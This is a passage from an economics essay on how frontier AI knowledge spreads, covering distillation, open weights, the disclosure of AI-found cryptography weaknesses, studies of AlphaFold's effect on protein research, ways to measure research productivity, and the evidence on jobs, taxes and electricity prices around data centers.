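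One possibility is that a developer copies a rival's model by putting many questions to it and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Stanford researchers did this in 2023, when they trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. The new model learns to imitate the original, but its developer doesn't learn how the original was made. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, but it is hard to detect everyone who does.

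Hiring spreads methods as well as results. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees from taking code or documents, but they can use their general skill and their memory of which approaches failed. One person may not know enough to transfer very much. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a large study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which bigger teams consistently produced more influential work. If a model also depends on the combined knowledge of a large team, a rival has to hire several people to reproduce it. Most of these moves are between AI companies, so they help competitors more than hospitals or universities.

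Suppliers spread improvements more widely. Nvidia provides more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and sells chips to competing AI companies, universities and governments. When it improves a chip for one large customer, the others can buy it too. Large government orders for integrated circuits helped civilian computer makers in the same way. Improvements that a company makes to chips it designs for its own use spread less easily.

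Open weights let outsiders adapt a model, but they don't reveal how the developer trained it. A hospital, for example, can make good use of a DeepSeek model without knowing how to build one. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on the transparency index on average, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, were all in the bottom half.

### Two discoveries about cryptography

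Knowledge that spreads easily can also do harm, and two announcements in late 2026 illustrate how companies may treat it differently.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods, based on problems about regular grids of points, that cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack with which a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the current American standards. The group expects others to improve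 the attack but still recommends switching to those standards.

Five days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both also moved their own switch to the newer standards up to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid.

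Publishing the lattice results was a standard knowledge spillover. Cryptographers anywhere can check the proofs, improve the attack and design stronger systems before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to run the attack. By contrast, if the weaknesses in current cryptography were published, attackers could exploit them before banks, hospitals and governments had replaced the vulnerable software, which may take years.

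The decision to withhold a method can be written as a simple comparison. Suppose publishing it now rather than in a year would be worth *b* to honest researchers, and that criminals who had the method during that year would do *h* of damage. Let *p* be the chance that criminals will find the method in time anyway. Waiting costs *b* and prevents an average of (1 − *p*) × *h* of damage, so it is the better choice if

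(1 − *p*) × *h* > *b*.

If *b* is $200 million and *h* is $2 billion, the companies should wait unless *p* is above 90 percent. They should reconsider over time, because the possible damage falls as people replace the vulnerable systems, and *p* may rise as other developers' models improve. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. A 1951 law introduced a similar review for US secrecy orders, which had no expiry date during the war. Each order now lapses after a year unless an agency renews it.

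Even without the method, the warning helps outsiders by giving them a reason to switch to safer standards sooner. But they could not tell from it which systems were at risk. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), although the companies had not said that the weaknesses affected Bitcoin.

Releasing a model's weights involves the same choice, but it is harder to reverse. A company can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded or make those people install a fix. The harm to subtract from the benefits is still only what the release adds. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how well the model could help with difficult laboratory problems in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk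 Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had done about as well, so anyone who wanted such help could already get it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends asking which groups would gain from a release, what each could use instead, and how soon defenders could put protections in place. A restriction that delays small hospitals by a year and well-funded attackers by a week does more harm than good. The case for waiting is stronger for the unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, because replacing the vulnerable systems protects people even if attackers later learn the method.

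### Apollo, defense research and frontier AI compared

Frontier AI is more open than classified research, but its knowledge spreads less through deliberate sharing than Apollo's did. Much of what outsiders get from closed AI companies comes through hiring, shared suppliers and imitation. These channels spread the ability to use and build similar models faster than they spread an understanding of how the best models work.

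| Route | Apollo | Classified defense research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Broad, since the law required NASA to spread its results | Blocked until officials lift the secrecy | Selective, with training code and data usually withheld |
| Licensing | NASA licensed patents and released software such as NASTRAN | Inventors under a secrecy order cannot get a patent to license | Closed companies sell access, while open-weight developers let users keep a copy |
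| Staff changing jobs | Easy, since contractors employed 90 percent of the workers | People can move but cannot legally share secrets | Common, though mostly between AI companies |
| Suppliers | Strong, as chipmakers also sold to civilian customers | Strong for parts, as with chips for the Minuteman missile | Strong for chips that anyone can buy |
| Copying | Possible for parts with civilian uses | Difficult while the product is out of sight | Open-weight models match released closed ones within months, partly by unknown means |

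## Testing the claim that AI speeds up science

AlphaFold 2, an AI model from Google DeepMind, offers the best test so far of whether AI speeds up science. The company gave the results away, and economists have had several years to study what scientists did with them.

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and from related proteins in other species. Every two years, teams compete to predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Through 2016, the winners' average scores rarely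 exceeded 40 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, and the judges had long regarded a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

In July 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold and 365,000 predicted protein structures, covering almost every human protein. A year later it had posted more than 200 million. These predictions are knowledge spillovers because anyone can use them for free. Their number is a poor guide to their value, though. At $100,000 each, experiments on 200 million proteins would have cost $20 trillion, and nobody would have paid for most of them. The benefit of the predictions depends on what scientists did differently with them.

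### What AlphaFold's users did

Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, call the model "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science to digital speed". They cite an "independent analysis" by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that researchers using AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more novel protein structures and that research linked to AlphaFold was twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

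The analysis appears in *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025). DeepMind supported the work, but the Lab kept control of the method and conclusions. That is a better arrangement than in NASA's 2023 impact study, which NASA staff managed. The study counts people as users once they cite AlphaFold or a paper that builds on it. It compares the change in their output with the change among similar structural biologists (scientists who work out the shapes of proteins).

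Individual users submitted 45 percent more structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, and 49 percent more "novel" ones, meaning the first on record for a protein. Whole laboratories submitted 27 percent more structures and 44 percent more novel ones. People who adopted other recent methods had much smaller gains or none.

The medical results are more mixed than they appear in DeepMind's summary. The doubling in clinical citations was measured across papers, and it came entirely from those connected to AlphaFold through at least one other paper. Researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold had no significant increase. Clinical citations are also rare, at about 9 for every 1,000 papers that cite AlphaFold directly. Users were 9 percent more likely to produce research relevant to disease, but papers linked to AlphaFold were no more likely than others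 to concern disease. The increase among users appears in the study's results, but its discussion section contradicts it.

Patents cited papers linked to AlphaFold 37 percent more often than other structural biology papers. However, papers linked to other new methods of predicting protein structure had a similar advantage, so the advantage may come from working with any new method. DeepMind writes that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that only about 28,000 of these took their method directly from AlphaFold, while the rest took theirs from later papers that built on it.

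The Lab does not claim to have shown that AlphaFold caused the higher output. It is reassuring that users' output was not already growing faster than their peers' before they adopted AlphaFold, but the definition of a user creates another problem. Papers that report new structures are among the most likely to cite AlphaFold, so someone who had spent three years on a difficult protein could become a "user" at about the time the structure came out. The study would then record a jump in output that AlphaFold had little to do with.

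### What happened to the whole field

Ryan Hill of Northwestern University and Carolyn Stein of the University of California, Berkeley, counted the experimental structures that scientists across the field deposited from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out Covid-19 proteins and large batches of near-duplicates. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold's release, and leading journals published about as many of the structures as before. For over 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period, scientists had collected the data after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

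AlphaFold changed how researchers work out the shapes of proteins. In the most common experiment, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the way the rays scatter. The reconstruction is easier if they can start from a similar shape. Before AlphaFold, they needed a related protein whose shape was already known. By early 2024, among reconstructions that used a starting shape but had no close relative with a known shape, more than half began with an AlphaFold prediction.

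Biologists who use protein structures but don't produce them changed what they studied after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins, only 8 percent of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The proteins that already had one gained little from a prediction, so they served as the comparison group. After the release, the number of papers on the other proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to that group, and by 35 to 40 percent in 2024.

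One such paper came from biologists studying fertilization in zebrafish. They knew the egg needed a certain protein for fertilization, but not how that protein recognized sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein led them to suspect that it joined two others to form the egg protein's partner, and their experiments confirmed this.

The relative increase doesn't show how much biology grew overall. Suppose half of the papers had been about previously unsolved proteins. A 20 percent relative increase could then mean 10 percent more papers in total, or the same total with about 5 papers in every 100 switched from other proteins to the previously unsolved ones. Switching could still be valuable if there was more to learn from the neglected proteins, but it wouldn't mean that research had sped up.

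Hill and Stein found no similar change in drug research. Testing whether small molecules stick to a protein is an early step in finding a drug, and published tests of this kind did not increase significantly for the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and companies leave much of this work unpublished. It may also be too early to see an effect, because researchers usually need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug that acts on it.

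### Why users can gain while the total stays flat

The 45 percent increase for users and the nearly flat total for the field could both be right. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. If the researchers who produced those structures made 45 percent more than they otherwise would have, about 6 of every 100 structures existed because of AlphaFold. The field's total would be only 7 percent higher, an increase that is easy to miss in a series that also reflects a pandemic and better microscopes.

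The total may not have risen even that much. Some of the users' advantage may come from being more ambitious or better funded than non-users. Users may also have taken grants and equipment time that others would have had. In a hypothetical field, 100 laboratories each produce 10 structures a year, and 20 of them adopt AlphaFold. If output rises to 13.3 structures at each adopting laboratory and falls to 9.2 at each of the others, adopters produce 45 percent more per laboratory than the others, but the field still produces about 1,000 structures a year.

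Hill and Stein's total has a weakness too, because nobody knows what it would have been without AlphaFold. A flat or falling number of experiments would not prove that AlphaFold had failed, because the public benefits if a free prediction saves a biologist from needing a $100,000 experiment. Hill and Stein also mention that specialists may keep doing experiments because they are trained to, even where a prediction would be good enough.

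### Whether AlphaFold widened or narrowed research

An AI model learns from existing data, so it might draw scientists toward subjects already well understood. It might also make unfamiliar subjects easier to approach. Economists and other researchers have found evidence of both effects in the same archive of protein structures.

Sun and colleagues argue that research became broader. They call a protein structure novel if nobody had deposited one for a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it had made confident predictions. Research on neglected human genes also stopped losing ground.

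Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and they used these scores to compare about 530,000 proteins. After the release, a protein with a confident prediction for its whole length received 41 percent more new structures than one with no confident prediction, and 64 percent more if scientists had already solved its structure. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase. Those proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved, and entirely new kinds of shape became less common.

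The 41 percent is a difference between proteins, so it does not mean that the field produced 41 percent more structures. It also compares the two extremes of confident coverage, whereas a protein in the top quarter received about 14 percent more structures than one in the bottom quarter. Mohnen and Gans acknowledge that the relative decline in first structures had partly begun before AlphaFold.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70 percent of their sequence, while Mohnen and Gans use 50 percent, so a protein that shares 60 percent with a solved relative could count as novel in the first study but not the second. The studies also make different comparisons. If AlphaFold had encouraged work on all unsolved proteins equally, a comparison with the field's earlier trend would have shown an effect, but a comparison between well-predicted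 and badly predicted proteins would not.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found the shift toward novelty mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. The evidence that research has broadened is stronger for biologists who use structures than for those who produce them. Hill and Stein studied a different collection of papers from Sun and colleagues, and both teams found that users of structures turned to less familiar proteins.

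If experiments become narrower, later AI models will have a narrower set of results to learn from. A laboratory that solves the structure of a protein unlike any other gives every future model information about a new kind of protein, but it receives little of that value itself. If AlphaFold makes follow-up work on familiar proteins more attractive, the public may get more experiments but fewer of those most useful for training future models. Mohnen and Gans do not estimate the size of this loss. The follow-up experiments are useful too, since many show how a protein moves or binds to a drug.

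### Proofs that anyone can use

The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are a simpler kind of spillover. They include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Anyone can build on a published proof without paying. When a computer can check the proof, outsiders don't have to trust the company or wait for experts to read hundreds of pages. The companies keep control of the models that found the proofs, but mathematicians don't need the models to use the theorems.

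Nobody knows what these proofs are worth economically. Mathematicians had already shown that many other results follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof establishes all of them at once, which is a large gain for mathematics. But anyone with a practical use for those results could already have assumed the hypothesis, because computers had checked trillions of cases without finding an exception. New methods in the proof may turn out to be worth more than the certainty. Number theory had few commercial uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to base encryption on it, so any estimate made within weeks of a proof would be a guess.

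It is somewhat easier to judge how much earlier the proof arrived. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so AI as a whole may have brought the proof forward by decades. Any single company probably brought it forward by much less, since its rivals' models were also solving famous problems that year.

### From AlphaFold to general models

AlphaFold, which DeepMind presents as a template for all of science, is a specialized model that does one job. The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that repeating its training would cost about $80,000 at 2026 cloud prices. That excludes salaries and failed attempts, but training a leading general model costs at least a thousand times as much. Taken alone, AlphaFold supports funding specialized models more than it supports building the most capable general one.

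AlphaFold is also an argument for funding data. It learned from about 170,000 experimental protein structures, which scientists had deposited in a free public archive since the 1970s, partly because journals required it. At $100,000 each, the structures would have cost about $17 billion to produce. DeepMind therefore benefited from a huge knowledge spillover before it created one. Few other sciences have such an archive, a precisely defined problem and a regular contest to test solutions. A government that wanted another AlphaFold might do better to create those conditions in other fields than to subsidize a larger chatbot.

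Supporters of general AI research can reply that AlphaFold depended on it. AlphaFold uses attention, a technique for working out which parts of an input are relevant to one another. AI researchers had developed attention for translating text and then published it. Work on general models may well produce more techniques that specialists can borrow. But this benefit requires companies to publish their methods, which they now do less often.

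The mathematical proofs are more direct evidence for general models. GPT-5's supposed breakthrough on the Erdős problems in October 2025 was only a literature search, but about a year later newer models were helping to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. Users of the older models could not have got the same results by waiting, so the most capable models clearly matter in mathematics.

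Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI, though. A computer can check a proof almost immediately, whereas a biologist with a new idea has to grow cells, run experiments and often repeat them. AlphaFold helps with that process because scientists can use its predictions to plan experiments. Another blogger, seongokryu, warns in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* that other kinds of AI may not complement experiments in the same way. A general model that proposed a thousand plausible drug targets a day could only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to be run.

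### How to measure a doubling of research productivity

Research productivity is the amount of useful research a country gets for its money and effort. The Genesis Mission's promise to double it within a decade requires growth of about 7 percent a year. AI can speed up some tasks enormously without coming close to that. If AI makes tasks that take up a share *s* of a project's time *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

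1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. If finding a protein's structure takes one year out of 12, getting the structure instantly makes the project only 9 percent faster. AI that makes tasks five times faster would have to help with 62.5 percent of the work to double a project's speed. Hill made a similar point in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), saying that fully automating any single task in drug discovery would not meaningfully change the rate of discovery. These calculations may be too pessimistic because they ignore improvements in quality. If better structures led researchers to choose better targets, fewer drugs would fail in expensive trials.

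The larger difficulty is deciding what to count as output. Yu (2026) found that structural biologists published no more papers after AlphaFold became available, but that other scientists cited their new projects 10 percent more. AlphaFold's effect looks different on every common measure:

| Measure | Apparent effect of AlphaFold | Why the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per structural biologist | None (Yu) | AI can make papers easier to write without making them more useful |
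| Citations to their new projects | 10 percent more (Yu) | Scientists partly compete for the same citations |
| Experimental structures in the whole field | Almost no change (Hill and Stein) | A good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary |
| Average quality of structures | Lower in papers citing AlphaFold (Sun and colleagues) | Scientists used AlphaFold on harder proteins |
| Published early drug tests | No detectable change (Hill and Stein) | Companies keep many tests secret, and benefits may come later |

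On average, structures from papers citing AlphaFold fitted the experimental data less well than other structures did. Their data were also less sharp, as one would expect for difficult proteins, and the difference in fit disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures with equally sharp data. An agency that judged AlphaFold by average quality would therefore have penalized scientists for attempting harder problems.

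National productivity statistics would avoid some of these problems, but they are too slow. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that most of the productivity gain came more than eight years after an increase in civilian research budgets, so a ten-year program would be nearly over before the statistics could show whether it had worked.

A better test would have independent experts list the specific results they wanted, such as a material with a certain strength or the function of a certain protein, and fix the list and the value of each result before the program began. Agencies could then measure what it cost to get those results, including salaries, equipment and computing. Computing should be counted at market prices because companies have pledged free credits to Genesis. If a laboratory produces 50 percent more but uses 25 percent more resources once the credits are included, its productivity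 has risen by only 20 percent.

The test would also need a fair comparison, since laboratories that volunteer for AI tools probably differ from those that don't. An agency with more good applicants than money could choose among them by lottery and follow both winners and losers. It should also track laboratories outside the lottery, in case the winners succeed partly by hiring staff away from them. Without a comparison group, the underlying trend could hide the program's effect. If productivity would otherwise have fallen by 3 percent a year, a program that kept it level for a decade would leave it 36 percent higher than it would have been, yet miss its target completely.

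A lottery with three groups could also show how much the newest models add. Suppose laboratories without AI produce 10 useful findings per million dollars, those with last year's model produce 14, and those with the newest model produce 15. The newest model would then have raised productivity by 50 percent compared with no AI, but by only 7 percent compared with last year's model. A government should use the 7 percent figure when deciding whether to subsidize the next model, and the 50 percent figure when deciding whether to give scientists access to AI.

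## Testing claims about jobs and growth around data centers

PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) estimates that the American data center industry supported 5.5 million jobs in 2024, and that each direct job in the industry supports 4.5 jobs elsewhere in the economy. The consulting firm wrote the report for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. The coalition's web page summarizing the results, *2026 PwC Report* (2026), raises the ratio to "more than 4.5", although PwC's figures give 4.47.

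Business groups make similar claims about single sites. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) credits a mid-sized center with 5,200 jobs. But in Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, the legislature's research staff found that a typical finished center employs about 50 people. George Mason University's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) reports the staff's estimate that the industry supports 74,000 jobs a year in the state, roughly four-fifths of them in temporary construction work. PwC's figure for Virginia is 201,100 jobs.

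### How PwC got 4.5

PwC used an input-output model, as NASA does for its impact reports. It counted about 1 million people who work in the industry and estimated that purchases and household spending supported another 4.5 million jobs.

About 1.7 million of those jobs come from building and equipping data centers. Excluding them, each direct job supports 2.8 others. Between 2023 and 2024, direct jobs rose by only 300, but the jobs PwC attributes to construction and equipment rose by 56 percent. The ratio rose from 3.7 to 4.5 in a year because companies were building more, and it would fall if they built less.

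Many of the "direct" jobs are not in data centers either. PwC includes web hosting, data processing and some computer services that companies in other industries provide. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), the previous edition, used a narrower definition and counted 603,900 direct jobs in 2023, while the new edition counts just over 1 million for the same year. Multiplying the 50 employees of a finished site by 4.5 is therefore not a sound way to estimate the jobs it supports.

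The supported jobs may also be far from the site. PwC counts 1,000 direct jobs in Wyoming in 2024 and 2,830 others that the state's own data centers support there. Only 850 of the 2,830 depend on running the centers, so once construction ends, each direct job supports less than one other job in the state.

The model assumes that every worker the industry needs is available at the current wage, so it doesn't subtract the work a hospital loses when its electrician leaves to wire a data center. The economist Michael Hicks writes in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this amounts to assuming every opening at a data center is a new job for the region. PwC acknowledges in its report that the results represent activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created".

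### Counties with and without data centers

Counting only the new jobs requires a fair comparison, which is as hard to find for data centers as it was for NASA's contractors. Developers look for power, fiber-optic lines, cheap land and often a growing economy. Bahar and Wright (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that private employment in counties that later got a large data center had grown by 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8 percent in other counties. A standard comparison suggested that the centers had raised employment by 15 percent. When they matched each data center county with others that had been growing at the same pace, the estimated effect fell to 4 to 5 percent.

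Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, as revised in August 2026, replaces that result. It draws on about 1,500 data centers and 52 projects that developers announced then canceled. Places with canceled projects make a better comparison because developers had wanted to build there too. In counties that got their first large center, employment rose over a decade by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. These industries are small, so the gains amount to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

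The earlier version implied about 500 more jobs in the information sector and 4,400 more jobs of all kinds in the median county, along with higher wages. People who still cite a gain of 4 to 5 percent are using a figure that its authors have withdrawn. The new estimate could be too high if developers canceled projects because the local economy or power supply was worse than they expected, since those counties might have grown more slowly anyway.

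Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech report larger gains in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). They compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term, and wages eventually rose by 5 percent. Nearly all of the gains were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent. The effect on jobs and wages in less populous counties was negligible, although rural unemployment fell slightly. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* explains that rural centers often have fewer than 100 permanent employees and bring in many specialized services from outside the county.

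Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, object that data centers' opening dates and locations are not random, even among similar counties. They predicted each county's data center growth from two older facts: its proximity to a long-distance fiber line and its 1980 share of the country's urban college population. They multiplied these by the growth of data center revenue abroad, which has little to do with conditions in any one American county. By 2020, each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue had raised employment by an estimated 3.9 percent.

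In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026) followed all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found smaller gains than the other studies did. Construction employment grew faster for a short time, but long-term gains were negligible. Neither large nor small centers attracted clusters of technology companies.

| Study | Comparison | Main estimate | Electricity prices |
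|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Built and canceled projects | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | No estimate |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first center, and similar counties without one | 4.1 percent more jobs in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere | Up about 5 percent |
| Alvarez and colleagues | About 3,100 counties with more or less predicted growth in data centers | 3.9 percent more jobs for each 2.7-fold rise in revenue | Up, but not in comparisons within states |
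| Hicks and colleagues | Texas counties with and without centers | No lasting gain | No estimate |

### Why the estimates differ

The two lowest estimates are closer than they look. In his earlier work on Texas, Hicks estimated that each new center added 153 data processing jobs, which is in the middle of the Brookings range, but he treated the result as zero because the margin of error was wide. In a county with 200,000 jobs, 150 more would raise employment by less than 0.1 percent, and ordinary fluctuations would hide the increase.

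Hicks also suspects that some of the new jobs are old ones under another name. Since 2010, the country has gained 256,000 jobs in data processing and lost 294,000 at wired telecommunications companies, and some of the same people may be doing similar work for the same employers. But relabeling doesn't explain the Brookings result well, because telecommunications employment rose in those counties too.

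The higher estimates are harder to believe when converted into jobs. In a metropolitan county with 200,000 jobs, a gain of 4.1 percent is 8,200 jobs. If the first data center employs 100 people, each of those jobs would have to support 81 others, which is 18 times the industry's own ratio. Later projects explain part of the gap, since about half of the counties in Bahar and Wright's earlier study later got more large centers. The rest may be growth that would have happened anyway.

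The results from Alvarez and colleagues raise the same doubt. In one check, they replaced revenue with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county had ever had a data center, and the estimated effect on employment by 2020 was 19 percent. Counties with many college graduates in 1980 had other reasons to prosper over the next 40 years. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, their main employment estimate fell from 3.9 to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Bahar and Wright tried a similar method, using high-voltage substations to predict where data centers would go. The substations also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, so they stopped relying on the method.

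In a revised version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues use a new prediction based on terrain and access points to the fiber network, and they still find gains in employment and wages. The new prediction is not systematically related to how counties fared before the data center boom, which answers much of the objection. A positive effect therefore remains plausible, especially in cities that already have the contractors and suppliers a data center needs. The rural result is less certain, because Bahar and Wright's earlier version found larger percentage gains in rural counties than in urban ones.

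Job growth also depends on the type of center. Brookings finds that data processing jobs grow around both "hyperscale" centers, which companies such as Google and Microsoft build for their own use, and "colocation" centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. Telecommunications jobs grow only around hyperscale centers, perhaps because a colocation center's tenants may have no staff nearby.

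### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise or lower electricity prices for a utility's other customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility has enough spare power plants and lines, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it has to spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents, unless regulators make the data center pay the difference.

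Data centers seem to have lowered electricity prices on average but raised them in some places. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that they slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Yue and Zeng found that prices rose by about 5 percent after a center opened, though they could measure prices only where a utility served a small enough area. The national average can fall while prices rise in places where the grid is short of capacity.

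Alvarez and colleagues estimate an effect on electricity prices of 0.009 by 2020, which is probably in dollars per kilowatt-hour. That would be 0.9 cents, or roughly 9 percent of a typical price. The figure is unlikely to mean 0.9 percent, because the average county's price increase since 1995, which they put at 0.038, would then be only 3.8 percent, and American electricity prices rose by about half in that time. The likely reason is that the inverse hyperbolic sine, the same substitute for logarithms that makes NASA's extra spending hard to estimate in *Moonshot*, leaves very small numbers almost unchanged. In comparisons within states the effect nearly disappears, either because state policies caused the original result or because utilities spread the cost across a whole state.

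Recent evidence from the largest American grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, is more worrying. Its power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings reports that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Their share is about $8 billion, or $125 for each person in the region.

Higher bills are a negative spillover. A 5 percent increase on a monthly bill of $150 costs a household $90 a year. In a county with 50,000 households, the total is $4.5 million a year. If the data center brought 150 lasting jobs, those households would be paying $30,000 a year for each job.

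### Tax breaks and the public cost of a job

For many counties, taxes are the largest benefit of data centers. The buildings are full of expensive equipment and require little spending on schools or roads. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers provided 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, according to Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026).

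Governments often give away much of this benefit to attract the jobs. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, and Texas expects its tax breaks to cost $9 billion by 2030. Luke Hill reports in *The Local Economic Effects of Data Centers* that Illinois has spent about $475 million on 339 data center jobs, or about $1.4 million per job.

Even that understates the cost of each job, because some of the companies would have come without a tax break. Abilene, Texas, approved an 86 percent cut in property tax for one developer in 2025. Suppose a similar project would otherwise owe $20 million a year and will employ 100 people. The following calculation uses Hill's figure that incentives decide about 12 percent of location choices:

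1. An 86 percent cut gives up $17.2 million a year, or $172 million over ten years. That is $1.72 million per job.
2. If a state makes 100 such deals, 88 of the developers would have built there anyway. The state and its counties lose $15.1 billion in taxes from them.
3. The other 12 developers come because of the tax break. They bring 1,200 jobs and pay the remaining 14 percent of their taxes, about $0.3 billion.
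4. The net cost is $14.8 billion for 1,200 jobs, or about $12.3 million each.

If each job supported two more nearby, the cost would still be about $4 million per job. The project's numbers are invented, but the method works for any deal.

A tax break can also pay for itself. Let *a* be the share of the tax that the government gives up and *p* the chance that the developer would otherwise go elsewhere. The government loses *a* of the tax if the developer would have come anyway, and gains 1 − *a* if not. It comes out ahead on average when

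*p* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*) × *a*,

which simplifies to *p* > *a*. An 86 percent break therefore needs at least an 86 percent chance that the developer would have left, before counting the cost of public services. A 20 percent break needs only a 20 percent chance.

Officials seldom know *p*, and developers have reason to exaggerate it. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes a secretive selection process that sets states and towns against each other and rushes officials into deals. The large technology companies probably care more about power, land and fiber than about tax breaks. Tax breaks equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, compared with 62 percent in counties with colocation centers. They are therefore most likely to change the decisions of colocation companies, which bring the fewest jobs.

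### From local growth to national growth

If Ohio and Texas offer tax breaks to attract a data center that a company would build in one of them anyway, the winning state gains jobs without adding to the national total. Its tax break only moves money from the public to the company. As with the moon program, adding up local gains can therefore exaggerate the national benefit.

Bahar and Wright checked for this in the earlier version of their paper. Employment in neighboring counties rose slightly for a few years and then returned to normal, and employment across whole commuting areas was 1.7 percent higher after six years. This is some evidence that data centers don't simply take workers from neighboring counties. But the method can't detect workers or projects that came from another part of the country, and the paper's main results have since changed.

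The age of the data is another reason for caution. The main estimates from Alvarez and colleagues stop in 2020, and the Texas and Brookings data stop in 2024. Researchers can measure effects over a decade only at centers that opened by about 2014, which companies built for websites, storage and business software. The largest AI sites are much bigger and will probably need more construction workers, put more strain on the grid and owe more tax, but their permanent staff may not grow in proportion. Hicks and colleagues think training AI models gives other companies little reason to locate nearby, because the computers can be far from their users.

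For the same reason, most of the value of an AI data center probably goes to people outside the county. PwC's model omits that value because it traces what data centers buy, not what their customers do with the computing.

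## Valuing what AI users gain

The best reason to think that frontier AI differs from Apollo is that those distant customers use chatbots directly, usually for free, whereas Apollo's civilian benefits were by-products.

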